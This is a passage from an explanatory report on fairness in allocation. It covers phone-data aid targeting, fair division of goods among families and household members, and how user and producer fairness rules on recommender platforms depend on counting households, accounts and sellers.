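These results describe a programme that ended in 2021, and phone use in Togo has surely changed since. A few years later, using phone records to choose who gets aid was still uncommon. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) gives two examples, Togo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a longer list of countries where researchers had used the same kind of data to map poverty or track people's movements after a disaster. Jordan's 2025 and 2026 reforms rely on linked government databases instead. Phone records are still attractive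 where no such databases exist, because phone companies already hold them and nobody has to visit a home. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* notes that the approach made fewer errors in Togo than alternatives without machine learning, though its accuracy varied by region.

Aiken and colleagues consider two ways to treat people who share phones more fairly. A programme could let any number of people register on one SIM card, but then a fraudster could sign up strangers and keep their money. Or it could keep the limit of one person per card and help people who share a phone to buy their own SIM cards, which cost far less than phones. They prefer the second option as a middle ground, but warn that other users of a shared phone might still take the money. In a programme like Novissi, a new SIM card also lets its owner register and be paid, but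 it has no past calls from which a model could estimate how poor the owner is.

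## Dividing food and other goods among households

A family can divide cash among its members however it likes, but everyone in a home uses the same garden or kitchen, whether or not it suits them. Anyone who wants to divide such goods fairly among households has to decide how many shares to make and whose opinion of a share counts. Similar problems arise inside the home when several people want food from the same pantry.

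### One share per family

Bade and Segal-Halevi (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, begin with several siblings who inherit their parents' goods. Economists have known since the 1960s how to divide goods fairly among siblings who live alone, but here each sibling has a spouse and children who will share the same furniture and trees. The model gives each family one bundle of goods. Every member consumes the whole bundle and has their own utility function for it. The *fair share* is the total divided by the number of families, so with three families it is a third of everything, whether a family has one member or six.

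The model assumes that there is no crowding, so this may be less unfair to large families than it sounds. If six people can enjoy a garden as fully as one person can, they don't need a bigger garden. The assumption fails for food. Suppose a family of six and a person living alone divide 70 kilograms of rice. With one share per household, each household gets 35 kilograms, which is less than 6 for each family member. With one share per person, the family gets 60 and the person living alone gets 10. The square-root equivalence scale would give them about 50 and 20. So the right number of shares depends on how much one person's use of a good leaves for the others.

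### Whose opinion of the share counts

Bade and Segal-Halevi take three tests of fairness from the theory of dividing goods among individuals. A division has the *fair-share guarantee* if each party likes their own bundle at least as much as the fair share. It is *envy-free* if each party likes their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's. It is *egalitarian-equivalent* if every party finds their own bundle exactly as good as the same reference bundle, even if the parties' bundles differ from one another.

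Applying each test to families requires deciding how their members' preferences count. On the *unanimous* reading, the division must pass the test for every member of every family. On the *aggregate* reading, it must pass for each family's single combined preference, based for example on the sum or product of its members' utilities. On the *collective* reading, a family prefers another bundle only if switching would make some member better off and none worse off.

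Suppose a couple's bundle gives the husband a utility of 1 and the wife 2, while the neighbours' bundle would give them 4 and 1. The division fails the unanimous test for envy, because the husband would rather have the neighbours' bundle. It passes the collective test, because the wife would not. The aggregate test depends on the formula. If the couple's preference is the sum of the two utilities, they envy the neighbours by 5 to 3. If it is the square root of the husband's utility plus the wife's utility, both bundles come to 3 and there is no envy. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove that this pattern is general. A division is unanimously envy-free if it passes under every way of combining the members' preferences, and collectively envy-free if it passes under at least one. (For the fair-share guarantee, the collective and unanimous readings coincide.)

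### What a fair division can guarantee

The results concern divisions that are also efficient, meaning no other division would make one person better off without making another worse off. There is always an efficient division that gives every member of every family at least their fair share. The proof measures each person's utility as a gain or loss compared with the fair share and applies leximin to everyone in all the families. Dividing the goods equally among the families would give everybody a gain of zero, so the leximin choice cannot leave anyone below zero. The list in this proof has one entry per person, but the zero point depends on the number of families.

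Envy is harder to avoid. If people like mixtures, two families can always divide goods efficiently without any member of either family envying the other. The division already gives everyone something at least as good as the fair share, which for two families is the average of their bundles. Anyone who preferred the other family's bundle to their own would also prefer this average to their own, so no one can envy the other family.

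The guarantee can fail with three families. Bade and Segal-Halevi consider a couple and two single people whose tastes lie between the husband's and the wife's. If a single person's bundle differs from the couple's, it must contain more of one good and less of the other. If the single person is content with this bundle, the spouse who is keener on the good it has more of will envy them. An envy-free division must therefore give both single people the same bundle as the couple. But the single people have different tastes, so they could both gain by trading with each other, and the division is not efficient.

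Unanimous egalitarian equivalence can conflict with efficiency even with two families. A husband and wife's tastes can differ in such a way that they both find their bundle exactly as good as the reference bundle only if the two bundles are identical. Two such couples must therefore hold the same bundle, and if one couple's tastes are different enough from the other's, a trade between the couples would benefit all four people.

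Whether a fair division exists can also depend on who lives with whom. Bade and Segal-Halevi describe six people with different tastes who form three couples, with each man and woman matched by the order of their tastes. With these couples, no efficient division is free of envy. If the same six people instead pair up so that the two keenest on one of the goods live together, as do the middle two and the two least keen, an efficient, envy-free division of the same goods exists.

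The collective reading allows a more general guarantee. If everyone strictly prefers mixtures and can always be made a little better off, then for any number of families there is an efficient division that gives each person at least their fair share and has no collective envy. One way to reach it is to give every family the same budget and let each buy the bundle that is best for its worst-off member, measured against the fair share.

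The family's choice to shop for its worst-off member matters. In another example, two couples have equal budgets, and the husbands decide to spend nine-tenths of each budget on their own favourite goods. Neither husband envies the other, so the division is fair by the preferences that the families act on. Yet both wives would be better off with half of everything, which would raise each wife's utility from about 0.37 to 0.5. An agency that asked only the head of each household would not learn that the wives preferred an equal split.

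### Charity and art

Equal budgets can be unfair even when a family treats its members equally. Bade and Segal-Halevi imagine three families that spend money only on charity and modern art. One cares only about charity, another only about art, and the third has members of both kinds. To make the example concrete, suppose the first two are single people, the third is a couple, and there is 300 to spend. Each person's welfare is the amount their household spends on what that person cares about.

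| Household budgets | Single, charity | Single, art | In the couple, charity | In the couple, art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 75, 75 and 150 for the couple | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If the couple has the same budget as each single person, each member of the couple envies a single person. To prevent this, the couple must spend at least as much on charity as the charity lover and as much on art as the art lover. The couple therefore needs as much money as the two single people together.

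The welfare rules rank these budgets differently, and the ranking under the sum of square roots reverses when the unit changes. If each person has one entry, the utilitarian totals are equal at 300, while the sum of square roots is higher with the larger budget for the couple (34.6 against 34.1). If the couple has one entry, at the mean of its members, equal budgets give both a higher sum of square roots (27.1 against 26.0) and a higher utilitarian total (250 against 225). Maximin favours the larger budget for the couple under both counts, because the couple's two members are always equally well off.

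The couple needs twice as much as a single person because its members disagree, not because it has two members. Bade and Segal-Halevi point out that the problem remains if a hundred people with identical tastes replace each single person. A hundred charity lovers in one home can all enjoy the same donation, so budgets of 75, 75 and 150 still prevent envy. Budgets in proportion to size would give each large family about 148.5 and the couple about 3. A utilitarian who counts persons would give the couple nothing, since a donation pleases a hundred people in a large family and only one in the couple.

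The case for extra money is much weaker when tastes are less extreme. In a milder version of the example, everyone likes both goods but puts twice as much weight on one. In the symmetric solution, the couple needs a budget only about 6% larger than a single person's. Compensating families for disagreement would also give them a reason to pretend to disagree.

### Goods that nobody can split

A car cannot be divided among families the way a budget can. If there are fewer cars than families, some family must go without, and neither the fair-share guarantee nor envy-freeness is possible. Economists therefore use a weaker standard, the *maximin share*. Suppose a person sorts the goods into as many piles as there are recipients, knowing they will get the pile they like least. Their maximin share is the most they can secure this way. Despite its name, the standard does not compare people's welfare,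 because each person's share depends only on their own valuations.

*Approximate Maximin Shares for Groups of Agents* (Suksompong, 2017) extends the idea to groups by making the number of piles equal to the number of groups. In one example, two groups divide four goods that one member values at 6, 3, 2 and 2. That person can put the first good in one pile and the rest in the other, so their maximin share is 6. If each group had two members and the calculation used one pile per person, the share would be only 2. Whether the calculation counts groups or people therefore changes what a person can reasonably demand, even though the goods go to the groups in either case.

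When each recipient is a single person, it is always possible to give everyone about three-quarters of their maximin share, but when the recipients are groups there may be no guarantee at all. *Ordinal Maximin Guarantees for Group Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2024) gives an example with two groups of three people and three items. Each person values two of the items at 1 and the third at 0, and each member of a group values a different pair. Everyone has a maximin share of 1, because they can split the items into two piles with a valued item in each. But one group must receive at most one item, so at least one of its members gets nothing they value.

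Suksompong works out which group sizes cause this problem when there are two groups. Everyone can be guaranteed some positive fraction of their share if one group has a single member, if both have two, or if one has three and the other two. That fraction is at least two-thirds for a couple and a single person, but the proven minimum for two couples is only one-eighth. In every other case, there are examples with four goods in which someone with a positive share must get nothing.

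These are worst cases, and typical cases are much better. Suksompong generated 100,000 problems with four goods and random valuations between 0 and 1. With two people in each group, some division gave everyone at least 90% of their share in more than 90% of the problems, and a full share in about 70%. With one group of three and one of two, the figures were about 82% and 49%. Relatives may agree more than people with random valuations, which would make a fair division easier.

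Another response is to lower the standard. Manurangsi and Suksompong let each person sort the goods into more piles than there are groups, which makes the worst pile, and so the person's guaranteed share, smaller. For two groups with n members in total, 1 + log₂ n piles, with the logarithm rounded up, are always enough for a division that satisfies everyone. A hundred people in two groups would need at most eight piles. However, the guaranteed share can be zero. Six people would need at most four piles, and in the example with three items nobody can put something they value in each of four piles. A division that gives them nothing therefore satisfies the standard.

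### Sharing out a pantry

The models above stop once each family has its bundle. *FairFRESH* (Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini, 2026) presents a system of the same name that recommends food within one household. It gives each member a separate list of foods from the household's pantry, so each person counts as one party. Most food recommenders rank foods for one user at a time and may recommend the last yoghurt to two people. FairFRESH assigns each food to at most one member, except in a later version for shared dishes.

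The system first gives each food a utility score between 0 and 1 for each member. A neural network estimates the score from the member's tastes, the food's popularity, advice about the member's health conditions, and whether the member ate that food the day before. Having eaten the food the day before stands in for having it in the pantry, because the data don't record what people had at home. The system lowers the score if the food breaks one of the member's dietary rules, such as a limit of 500 mg of sodium per serving for someone with high blood pressure. After the division, a separate filter removes any food that still breaks a rule.

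These scores are a rather weak measure of welfare. Sathvik and colleagues trained the network to predict which foods people would report eating the next day. Its top 20 recommendations contained 29% of those foods on average, but only 8% when the researchers removed data on the previous day. Repeating the previous day's foods did slightly better than the network, at 32%. If someone ate little but toast yesterday because they had no other food, the network will probably still give toast a high score for them.

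To divide the pantry, the system starts with empty lists. At each step it chooses one member and gives that member the remaining food with their highest score, until everybody has 20 foods or nothing suitable remains. A member's utility is the sum of their scores. The three rules differ only in how they choose who goes next:

- The utilitarian version chooses the member whose best remaining food has the highest score.
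- The maximin version chooses the member with the lowest total so far.
- The Nash version divides the score of each member's best remaining food by that member's total so far, and chooses the member with the highest ratio. (It adds a tiny constant to the total to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose Ana has a total of 4 and her best remaining food scores 0.9, while Ben has a total of 3.5 and his scores 0.7. The utilitarian version chooses Ana because her next food scores higher, and the maximin version chooses Ben because he has less. The Nash version divides each person's next score by their current total, which gives 0.225 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, so Ana goes next. If Ben had 3, his ratio would be 0.233 and he would go first.

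Choosing step by step is not guaranteed to find the best overall division. In a check on four-person households, the utilitarian version reached about 98% of the best possible value for its objective, and the maximin version reached about 95% for its own. The Nash version reached about 99% of an upper bound on a slightly modified form of its objective.

Sathvik and colleagues compared the rules on 100 four-person households. They also tested a simpler method that merges the members' individual top-20 lists in order of score and skips any food that another member already has.

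| Method | Utility of the worst-off member | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lists | 5.35 | 0.192 |
| Utilitarian | 7.64 | 0.146 |
| Maximin | 8.75 | 0.088 |
| Nash | 8.56 | 0.112 |

The three welfare rules rank as expected in the first column, since maximin is designed to maximize that figure. Switching from the utilitarian rule to maximin raises the worst-off member's utility by 1.11, and switching to the Nash rule achieves more than four-fifths of that gain. None of the three rules clearly predicted people's next-day foods better than the others. Merging the lists does badly partly because a member who loses a contested food may run out of alternatives and end up with fewer than 20 foods.

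Round robin, a very simple method, did almost as well as the Nash rule. The members take turns in a fixed order to pick their favourite remaining food. On a separate set of four-person households, round robin had a slightly lower Gini coefficient than the Nash rule (0.097 against 0.106) and about the same accuracy.

The researchers assembled these households at random from unrelated respondents to an American health survey. They also invented the pantry stocks, using common words in food descriptions as substitutes for ingredients. Members of a real household tend to eat the same dinner, so they would probably compete for the same foods more often. Real households also include small children, who need less food than adults. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how unequal real homes are.

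FairFRESH also applies its rule to one household at a time, so its maximin version helps the worst-off member of each home using only the food in that home. It never compares someone with a poor pantry to a neighbor with a full one. A maximin rule for all 400 people would start with the worst-off person across all the homes and might require moving food between homes.

### When one member's scores are too high

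Adding or comparing members' utilities makes sense only if a score of 0.6 means the same thing for everyone. The scores might not be comparable, for example because the network makes more confident predictions about people with longer histories. To test how much this matters, Sathvik and colleagues picked one member of each household at random, doubled or halved all of that member's scores, and divided the pantry again.

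Doubling one member's scores changed 35% of the assignments under the utilitarian rule and raised that member's utility, measured by the original scores, by 16%. Under maximin, halving the scores changed 41% of the assignments and raised the member's utility by 13% on the same measure, because the member looked worse off. Under the Nash rule, halving the scores changed 1.5% of the assignments and doubling them changed 0.2%, and the member gained practically nothing.

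To see why, suppose two members will get one food each. The first scores the foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second scores them at 0.2 and 0.5. The utilitarian rule gives the second food to the second member, for a total of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the first member's scores double to 0.2 and 0.6, the totals become 0.7 and 0.8, and the first member gets the second food. The Nash rule gives it to the first member even before the doubling, because 0.3 × 0.2 is more than 0.1 × 0.5. Doubling one member's scores doubles both products, so the larger one stays larger. The few changes in the experiment came from the order in which members with empty lists made their first pick. When the researchers fixed that order, no assignment changed.

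For a utilitarian, doubling a person's scores has the same effect as listing that person twice. Under the Nash rule, which multiplies scores, doubling a person's scores never changes which division wins, but listing the person twice can. Suppose one division gives two members scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3 each. The products are 0.12 and 0.09, so the first division wins. If the first member is listed twice, the products become 0.024 and 0.027, and the second division wins. A designer who chooses the Nash rule because the scores are unreliable therefore still needs a reliable count of people. Maximin works the other way, since a duplicate entry never changes the minimum score but a change of scale can.

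The Nash rule's insensitivity to scale is an advantage only if the differences in scale are errors. If one member's scores are twice as high because that person really would benefit twice as much, the difference still has no effect on the allocation. The rule also does not prevent all manipulation, as Sathvik and colleagues note, because a member could still gain by misreporting which foods they prefer.

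### One choice for everybody

Many household decisions, such as what to cook for dinner or which film to watch, usually produce one shared result instead of separate portions. Group recommenders make such choices by combining the members' ratings into one score for each option. *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu, 2015) defines two popular methods. Aggregate voting, which other researchers call the additive strategy, adds up the members' ratings. *Least misery* uses only the lowest rating. These are the utilitarian and maximin rules, with ratings in place of welfare.

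Suppose five friends rate two restaurants from 1 to 5. Four of them give the first restaurant a 5, and the fifth gives it a 1. The same four give the second restaurant a 4, and the fifth gives it a 3. The additive strategy selects the first restaurant by 21 to 19, and least misery selects the second by 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratings, as the Nash rule would, also selects the second, by 768 to 625. But least misery depends heavily on how people use the scale. If the fifth friend never gives any restaurant more than a 2 and the others never go below 3, the fifth friend's ratings will decide every choice.

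Basu Roy and colleagues also study how a company should divide its users into groups, for instance when a travel agency can offer only 25 tours. They maximise the sum of the groups' scores, so the unit is the group, and under least misery a group of one has as much weight as a group of four. In their first example, six users rate three items, and the company may form three groups and recommend one item to each. Putting the second and third users each in a group of their own and the other four together gives group scores of 5, 5 and 1, a total of 11. Pairing the users in list order gives 3, 5 and 1, a total of 9. But if ties go to the item with the highest sum of ratings, the six users' own ratings total 22 under the first grouping and 24 under the second. Neither grouping is the best possible, but the comparison shows that adding group scores can favour a grouping that a utilitarian who counts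 persons would reject.

Real groups do not follow any of these rules closely. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used data on 282 people in 79 groups, who rated ten travel destinations individually and then chose one together. Averaging and multiplying the ratings were among the best fixed rules for predicting a group's choice, but least misery was not. A statistical model that learned from other groups' average ratings predicted the choice correctly nearly half the time, compared with 37% for people who saw the individual ratings. These results show only how groups choose, and a group may well override a member it ought to protect.

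People whose preferences a system overrides should at least be able to see how it did so. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), Waterschoot, Tintarev and two co-authors tested whether explanations help. They showed 271 participants fictional groups of five people, in which four had similar tastes and one disagreed. A system recommended restaurants by the additive strategy, by least misery or by approval voting, which counts the ratings above a threshold. Participants saw no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a sentence with a chart. They then predicted recommendations, looked for errors and said which change in the ratings would alter the result.

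The explanations made no significant difference, but the rule did. Participants who saw least misery scored higher on these tasks than those who saw approval voting, and those who saw the additive strategy felt they understood the system better than the approval-voting group did. The study did not examine whether the rules were fair to the person who disagreed. Its explanation that least misery had selected a restaurant because no member had "a real problem with it" was also misleading. The rule guarantees only that the lowest rating is as high as possible, and that rating can still be a 1.

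### Taking turns with a shared dinner

Sathvik and colleagues extend FairFRESH to dishes that a household cooks once for everyone. The system chooses one grain dish and one lentil or bean dish, both safe for every member, to give the worst-off member the highest possible score. It fills the remaining places on each member's list by the Nash rule. Sharing used about a third less of the pantry than cooking a separate grain and lentil dish for each person, while average utility fell by 3% or 4%.

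In one household that the paper describes in detail, all four members had lower utility scores with shared bread and beans than with separate foods, so every rule in this report would keep the separate foods. The argument for sharing is that it used less of the pantry and gave everyone a complete meal, neither of which counts towards anyone's score.

A household can also rotate its shared dishes over a week. In simulations with Indian recipes and invented tastes, the worst-off member's average utility from shared dishes was 0.978 when the household cooked the best pair of dishes that its ingredients could sustain all week, and 1.334 when it rotated dishes. The paper reports a gain of 38%, although these two averages imply 36%. With an unlimited pantry, rotation raised that average only from 1.329 to 1.365, or about 3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making better use of limited ingredients,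 and only a little from letting members take turns with their favourites.

The calculation also assumes that a good dinner on Tuesday makes up for a bad one on Monday. Suppose two people eat the same dish each night. One dish is worth 2 to the first person and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 2 to the second, and a third is worth 0.9 to both. If they alternate between the first two dishes over an even number of dinners, each person averages 1. If each person's average is one entry, the maximin choice is to alternate. If each person's dinner on each day is a separate entry, alternating has a minimum of 0, so the maximin choice is the third dish every night.

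## Recommender platforms: users, accounts and producers

Most of what online platforms recommend comes from someone who gains when people choose it. A music service affects musicians as well as listeners, and a marketplace affects sellers as well as shoppers. Such a platform has at least two groups of affected parties, and what is best for one group can be bad for another.

Researchers usually measure fairness to users separately from fairness to producers. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, call these consumer fairness and producer fairness. Measures of consumer fairness usually test whether some users get worse recommendations than others. On the producer side, as Rampisela (2025) explains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, most measures compare exposure, which is roughly how often and how prominently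 the system shows each item. Exposure is a stand-in for the welfare of the people behind the items, such as a song's singer, because the items themselves have no welfare.

Two lists may also leave out some affected parties. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) point out that a songwriter may earn royalties when a system recommends a song that someone else performs, and that when a system suggests children's books to teachers, the children who receive the books are not its users. The company that runs the platform also has interests.

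The designer of a maximin rule has to specify which group's worst-off member it protects. If every listener prefers the same song, applying maximin to listeners means playing that song to everyone, while applying it to songs means playing the other songs to some listeners too.

### A guarantee for each side

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study how much one side's guarantee costs the other. In their model, the platform recommends one item to each user, and may choose it at random with whatever probabilities it likes. A successful recommendation benefits the user and the item equally, by an amount such as the chance of a purchase. The model then gives everyone on both lists a score between 0 and 1:

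- A user's score is their expected benefit divided by the benefit of getting their favourite item.
- An item's score is its expected total benefit divided by the total it would get if the platform recommended it to every user.

The platform first works out the highest minimum score it could guarantee to all items. It then chooses a fraction γ of that guarantee to enforce and, among the policies that meet this requirement, picks the one with the highest minimum user score. Both sides get a maximin rule, but the items' rule constrains the users'. When γ is 0, each user gets their favourite item and scores 1.

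How much users lose when γ is raised depends on how much their tastes differ. Suppose there are ten listeners and two songs, and each listener values one song at 9 and the other at 1. If five listeners prefer each song, the platform can give everyone their favourite. Each song then gets a benefit of 45 out of a possible 50, a score of 0.9. No policy could guarantee both songs a higher score, so the platform can apply the strictest guarantee for songs without making any listener worse off.

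If all ten listeners prefer the first song, the highest score that both songs can be guaranteed is 0.5, which is reached by playing each half the time. Every listener's score then falls from 1 to 0.56. Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two types of user who rank any number of items in opposite orders. Users lose least when the two types are equally common, and they lose more as the split becomes more uneven.

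They conclude that a platform should apply an item guarantee to its whole population of users rather than separately within sub-markets. So which users the guarantee covers also affects how much it worsens their recommendations. If it covers only jazz fans, the platform has to find an audience for the least popular jazz record among people with similar tastes.

To test the model, Greenwood and colleagues built a recommender for computer science preprints on the website arXiv. The items were 14,307 papers from 2020, and the users were 20,512 authors who had posted papers earlier. They measured the benefit of a recommendation as the similarity between the new paper's text and the closest of the user's earlier papers. Without any guarantee, on average more than 47% of papers had practically no chance of reaching anyone, even when there were as many users as papers.

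The researchers then drew samples of 200 papers and about 500 authors. In random samples, enforcing up to 90% of the best possible guarantee for papers left the worst-off author only a little worse off on average, but the loss rose steeply as γ approached 1. The loss was larger when all the authors came from one cluster with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

The users in this experiment also write papers, so many of them have interests as both users and producers. Someone who posted ten papers in 2020 could have ten entries on the list of items but only one on the list of users.

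### Newcomers

A platform knows little about a new user's tastes, so it commonly assumes they match the average tastes of existing users. This makes newcomers' preferences look weaker than they are. If the platform also guarantees exposure for unpopular items, it may show those items to the users who seem to mind them least, who will often be newcomers.

Suppose a service has three songs and 100 listeners. It knows that 35 listeners value the songs at 10, 2 and 1, and that another 35 value them at 1, 2 and 10. The remaining 30 are newcomers, half with the first set of tastes and half with the second, but the service cannot tell which is which. It estimates that each newcomer values the songs at 5.5, 2 and 5.5.

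Without a guarantee for songs, the service can pick the first or third song at random for each newcomer, which gives newcomers an expected score of 0.55. With the strictest guarantee, the service must find listeners for the unpopular second song. The first song loses 10 when a known fan is moved away from it, but appears to lose only 5.5 when a newcomer is moved, so the best policy by these estimates gives the second song to all 30 newcomers and about a quarter of the other users. The newcomers' true score is then 0.2, while the known users average 0.8. If the service had known everyone's tastes, it could have shared the burden equally, and everyone would have scored 0.62.

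Greenwood and colleagues prove how large this effect can be in a model with two opposed user types. When items have no guarantee, poor estimates reduce the worst-off user's score by at most half. With the strictest guarantee, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. In both cases the platform tries to maximise the minimum user score, but it relies on poor estimates of those scores.

The preprint data were more reassuring. The researchers treated a random 10% of authors as newcomers and estimated their interests from the averages of the rest. The worst-off author did badly even without a guarantee for papers, so adding one made little difference. On average, the guarantee did not increase the damage from poor estimates. These results come from one recommender, and a guarantee could do more harm on a service whose initial estimates are better.

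### Longer lists

Most platforms recommend more than one item at a time. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) extends the model to lists of k different items and measures a producer's utility by the number of users who see its item. It uses film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon, and simulated data. A guarantee for producers barely reduced mean user utility when each user received one item, but the strictest guarantee reduced it by 15–25% when each user received ten.

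Their explanation is that a producer that must reach a minimum audience can usually do so among users who like its item nearly as much as their favourite. In a list of ten, most slots already hold something other than the user's favourite, and the user's losses from each substitution add up. The effect should be largest where many users like the same few producers.

Arithmetic may explain some of the difference in the film data. If the experiment used the full dataset of 943 users and 1,680 films, then at k = 1, where each user sees one film, at least 737 films reach nobody. The highest minimum audience a platform can guarantee is therefore zero, and enforcing it does not make recommendations any worse for users. With ten films per user, the highest minimum is five. This would not explain the Amazon and simulated results, where there are as many users as producers, so every producer can be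 guaranteed at least one user even at k = 1.

Seputis and colleagues also propose an alternative to mean user utility, which can hide people whom the system serves badly. They divide the users into groups, for example by favourite film genre. A user's loss is the fraction of relevance they give up compared with their ten best items (if k is 10), and a group's loss is the average over its members. The new objective, called conditional value at risk, is the average loss among the worst-served fraction of groups. If L₁, …, L_G are the losses of G groups and α sets the fraction to ignore, it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds τ, of

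τ + [max(L₁ − τ, 0) + … + max(L_G − τ, 0)] / ((1 − α)G).

If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.3, the average of the two largest losses. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary mean, 0.2. As α approaches 1, the result becomes 0.4, the largest loss, so minimising it is the maximin rule for groups. Seputis and colleagues set α to 0.95 in their main comparison of methods on the Amazon data. This was in effect already maximin, because the data have 18 groups and 5% of 18 is less than one group.

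In their experiments, this objective left smaller gaps between groups than maximising either the mean or the minimum individual utility. But it treats each group as one unit and averages over its members. A group with a loss of 0.1 might contain nine users who lose 0.05 and one who loses 0.55. A small group also counts as much as a large one. The objective protects people with unusual tastes only if the platform has grouped them together.

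### Items and their producers

Seputis and colleagues assume that each producer offers one item, so they do not have to choose between counting items and counting producers. On a real marketplace, that choice can matter more than the rule. Suppose one seller offers fifty products, another offers one, and the site has 5,100 recommendation slots. If each product has an equal claim, the first seller gets 5,000 slots and the second gets 100. If each seller has an equal claim, they get 2,550 each, or 51 for each of the first seller's products.

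Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, make this choice explicit. They add up the exposure of all of a provider's items. An item at rank r gets 1/log₂(1 + r), so first place is worth 1 and third place 0.5. Their default target is an equal share of exposure for each provider, but they allow others, including a share proportional to the size of the provider's catalogue. Under that target, the seller with fifty products is again due fifty times as much exposure as the other.

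A similar choice appears as a weight in Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*. Their method maximises the average quality of users' recommendations plus a multiple of

min(e₁/γ₁, e₂/γ₂, …),

where e is the number of times a provider's items appear and γ is now the provider's weight. The two sides follow different rules, since users enter through an average and providers through a minimum. In their small example, two providers with three items each have equal weights of 6. One gets two appearances and the other gets four, so the minimum is 2/6.

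The weights decide who counts as worst off. If the seller with fifty products gets 500 appearances and the other gets 20, equal weights make the small seller the worst off. If the weights are the catalogue sizes, the figures are 10 and 20, and the same maximin rule now favours the large seller. (Maximin ignores weights of the usual kind, but these change the size of the entry itself.)

Counting items seems hard to defend as a way of counting affected parties, because someone who lists fifty products is still one person. But counting sellers is not the same as counting people either, since Burke and colleagues note that a provider can be an individual or an organisation. A seller with fifty products might be a firm with twenty employees or one person clearing out an attic.

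Equal exposure may also benefit providers unequally. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) objects that existing ranking methods assume all providers benefit equally from exposure and ignore their individual needs. A hundred extra views might bring one seller enough sales to cover the rent and make no noticeable difference to another. A prioritarian would need to know about such differences, but according to Burke and colleagues, typical recommendation datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the consumers. Platforms can probably count a seller's items far more easily than the people who depend on the sales.

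On a dating site, the recommended "items" are people, so they clearly have interests. Each user both receives recommendations and appears in other users' lists. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) compares maximising the total number of expected matches with a Nash rule, which uses the product of the utilities on each side. The total is the same whichever side the platform counts, because every match involves one person from each side. The Nash rule has to treat the sides separately, because one side's product can rise while the other's falls. The method therefore improves the two products in turn.

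In a simulation with 75 people on one side, 50 on the other and no generally popular users, maximising the total gave 136.4 expected matches and the Nash method gave 136.0. Tomita and Yokoyama also counted cases of envy, where someone would expect more matches if they had another person's places in the recommendation lists. The larger side had about 20 cases under the first method and almost none under the second. So in this setting, the Nash method divided attention much more fairly and reduced the expected total by less than half a match.

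### One person with several accounts

Platforms usually identify people by their accounts. Togo's aid programme could use voter IDs to stop anyone from registering twice, but a site that asks only for an email address has no such protection.

In the earlier example of two households, policy X gives a person living alone a welfare level of 5 and the members of a family of four 9, 9, 9 and 1. Policy Y gives the person living alone 9 and each family member 4. In a platform version of the example, each family member has one account, the person living alone has five, and the system treats each account as a separate person.

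| What the rule compares | One account each, X | One account each, Y | Five for the single person, X | Five for the single person, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 33 | 25 | 53 | 61 |
| Sum of square roots | 12.24 | 11 | 21.18 | 23 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Product | 3,645 | 2,304 | 2,278,125 | 15,116,544 |

The utilitarian, prioritarian and Nash rules all switch from X to Y, while maximin selects Y either way. With five accounts, the single person's gain of 4 under Y counts as 20, more than the family's total loss of 12. Dividing by the number of accounts doesn't prevent the switch, because that number is the same under both policies. Maximin is unaffected because duplicating an entry doesn't change the minimum.

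In this example, it takes four accounts to change the utilitarian verdict, three to change the prioritarian verdict and two to change the Nash verdict. The Nash rule is therefore the easiest to manipulate here, although it was the least sensitive to errors of scale in the household food experiments.

Leximin is slightly more vulnerable to duplicate accounts than maximin. Suppose one option gives two people 1 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. Leximin ranks the options equally. But if the first person opens a second account, the sorted lists become 1, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 3, and leximin picks the second option, which gives that person 3 instead of 1.

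Maximin is also vulnerable when a person's accounts each record only part of that person's welfare. Suppose two sellers compete for 60 places in a site's recommendations, and maximin gives them 30 each. If one seller opens a second shop under another name, maximin gives each of the three shops 20, so that seller now has 40. Each of the seller's shops looks like a separate seller with less exposure than its owner has. Guaranteeing exposure for every item creates a similar incentive to list the same product several times. A platform that adopts maximin for its producers therefore still has to know which shops belong to the same person.

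### Several people with one account

Sharing an account removes people from the list. If the family of four has a single account and the system records its mean welfare, the person at 1 is averaged into an entry of 7, and maximin switches from Y to X, as it did when the analyst counted households. A shared account can therefore hide somebody who is badly off, while extra accounts make one person count too much but cannot hide anyone.

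But platforms usually observe what someone chose on the account rather than the family's average welfare, so the heaviest user tends to dominate. Suppose a father watches eight of the ten programmes on an account and his two children watch one each. A recommender that always predicts the father's choices and never the children's is right 80% of the time. If each person counts equally, its average accuracy is 33%, and the children get nothing useful.

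The interview study *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) describes one streaming account with at least nine users and another with at least five. People who shared to split the cost were more likely to leave or be replaced than those who shared casually. One account owner looked online for a replacement when a member left. Another participant had used an account for more than a year and a half without meeting its owner.

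Some recommenders try to identify who is behind an account. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DisenReason*, note that most systems that learn from a sequence of choices assume one person per account, and that methods for shared accounts typically assume the same fixed number of people behind each. Their system estimates the number separately for every account. It splits the viewing history into faster and slower rhythms, on the theory that different people have different habits, and combines these into one summary of the account. It then extracts a pattern that might represent one viewer, subtracts it from the summary, and looks for another in what remains. It stops when a new pattern closely resembles the previous one.

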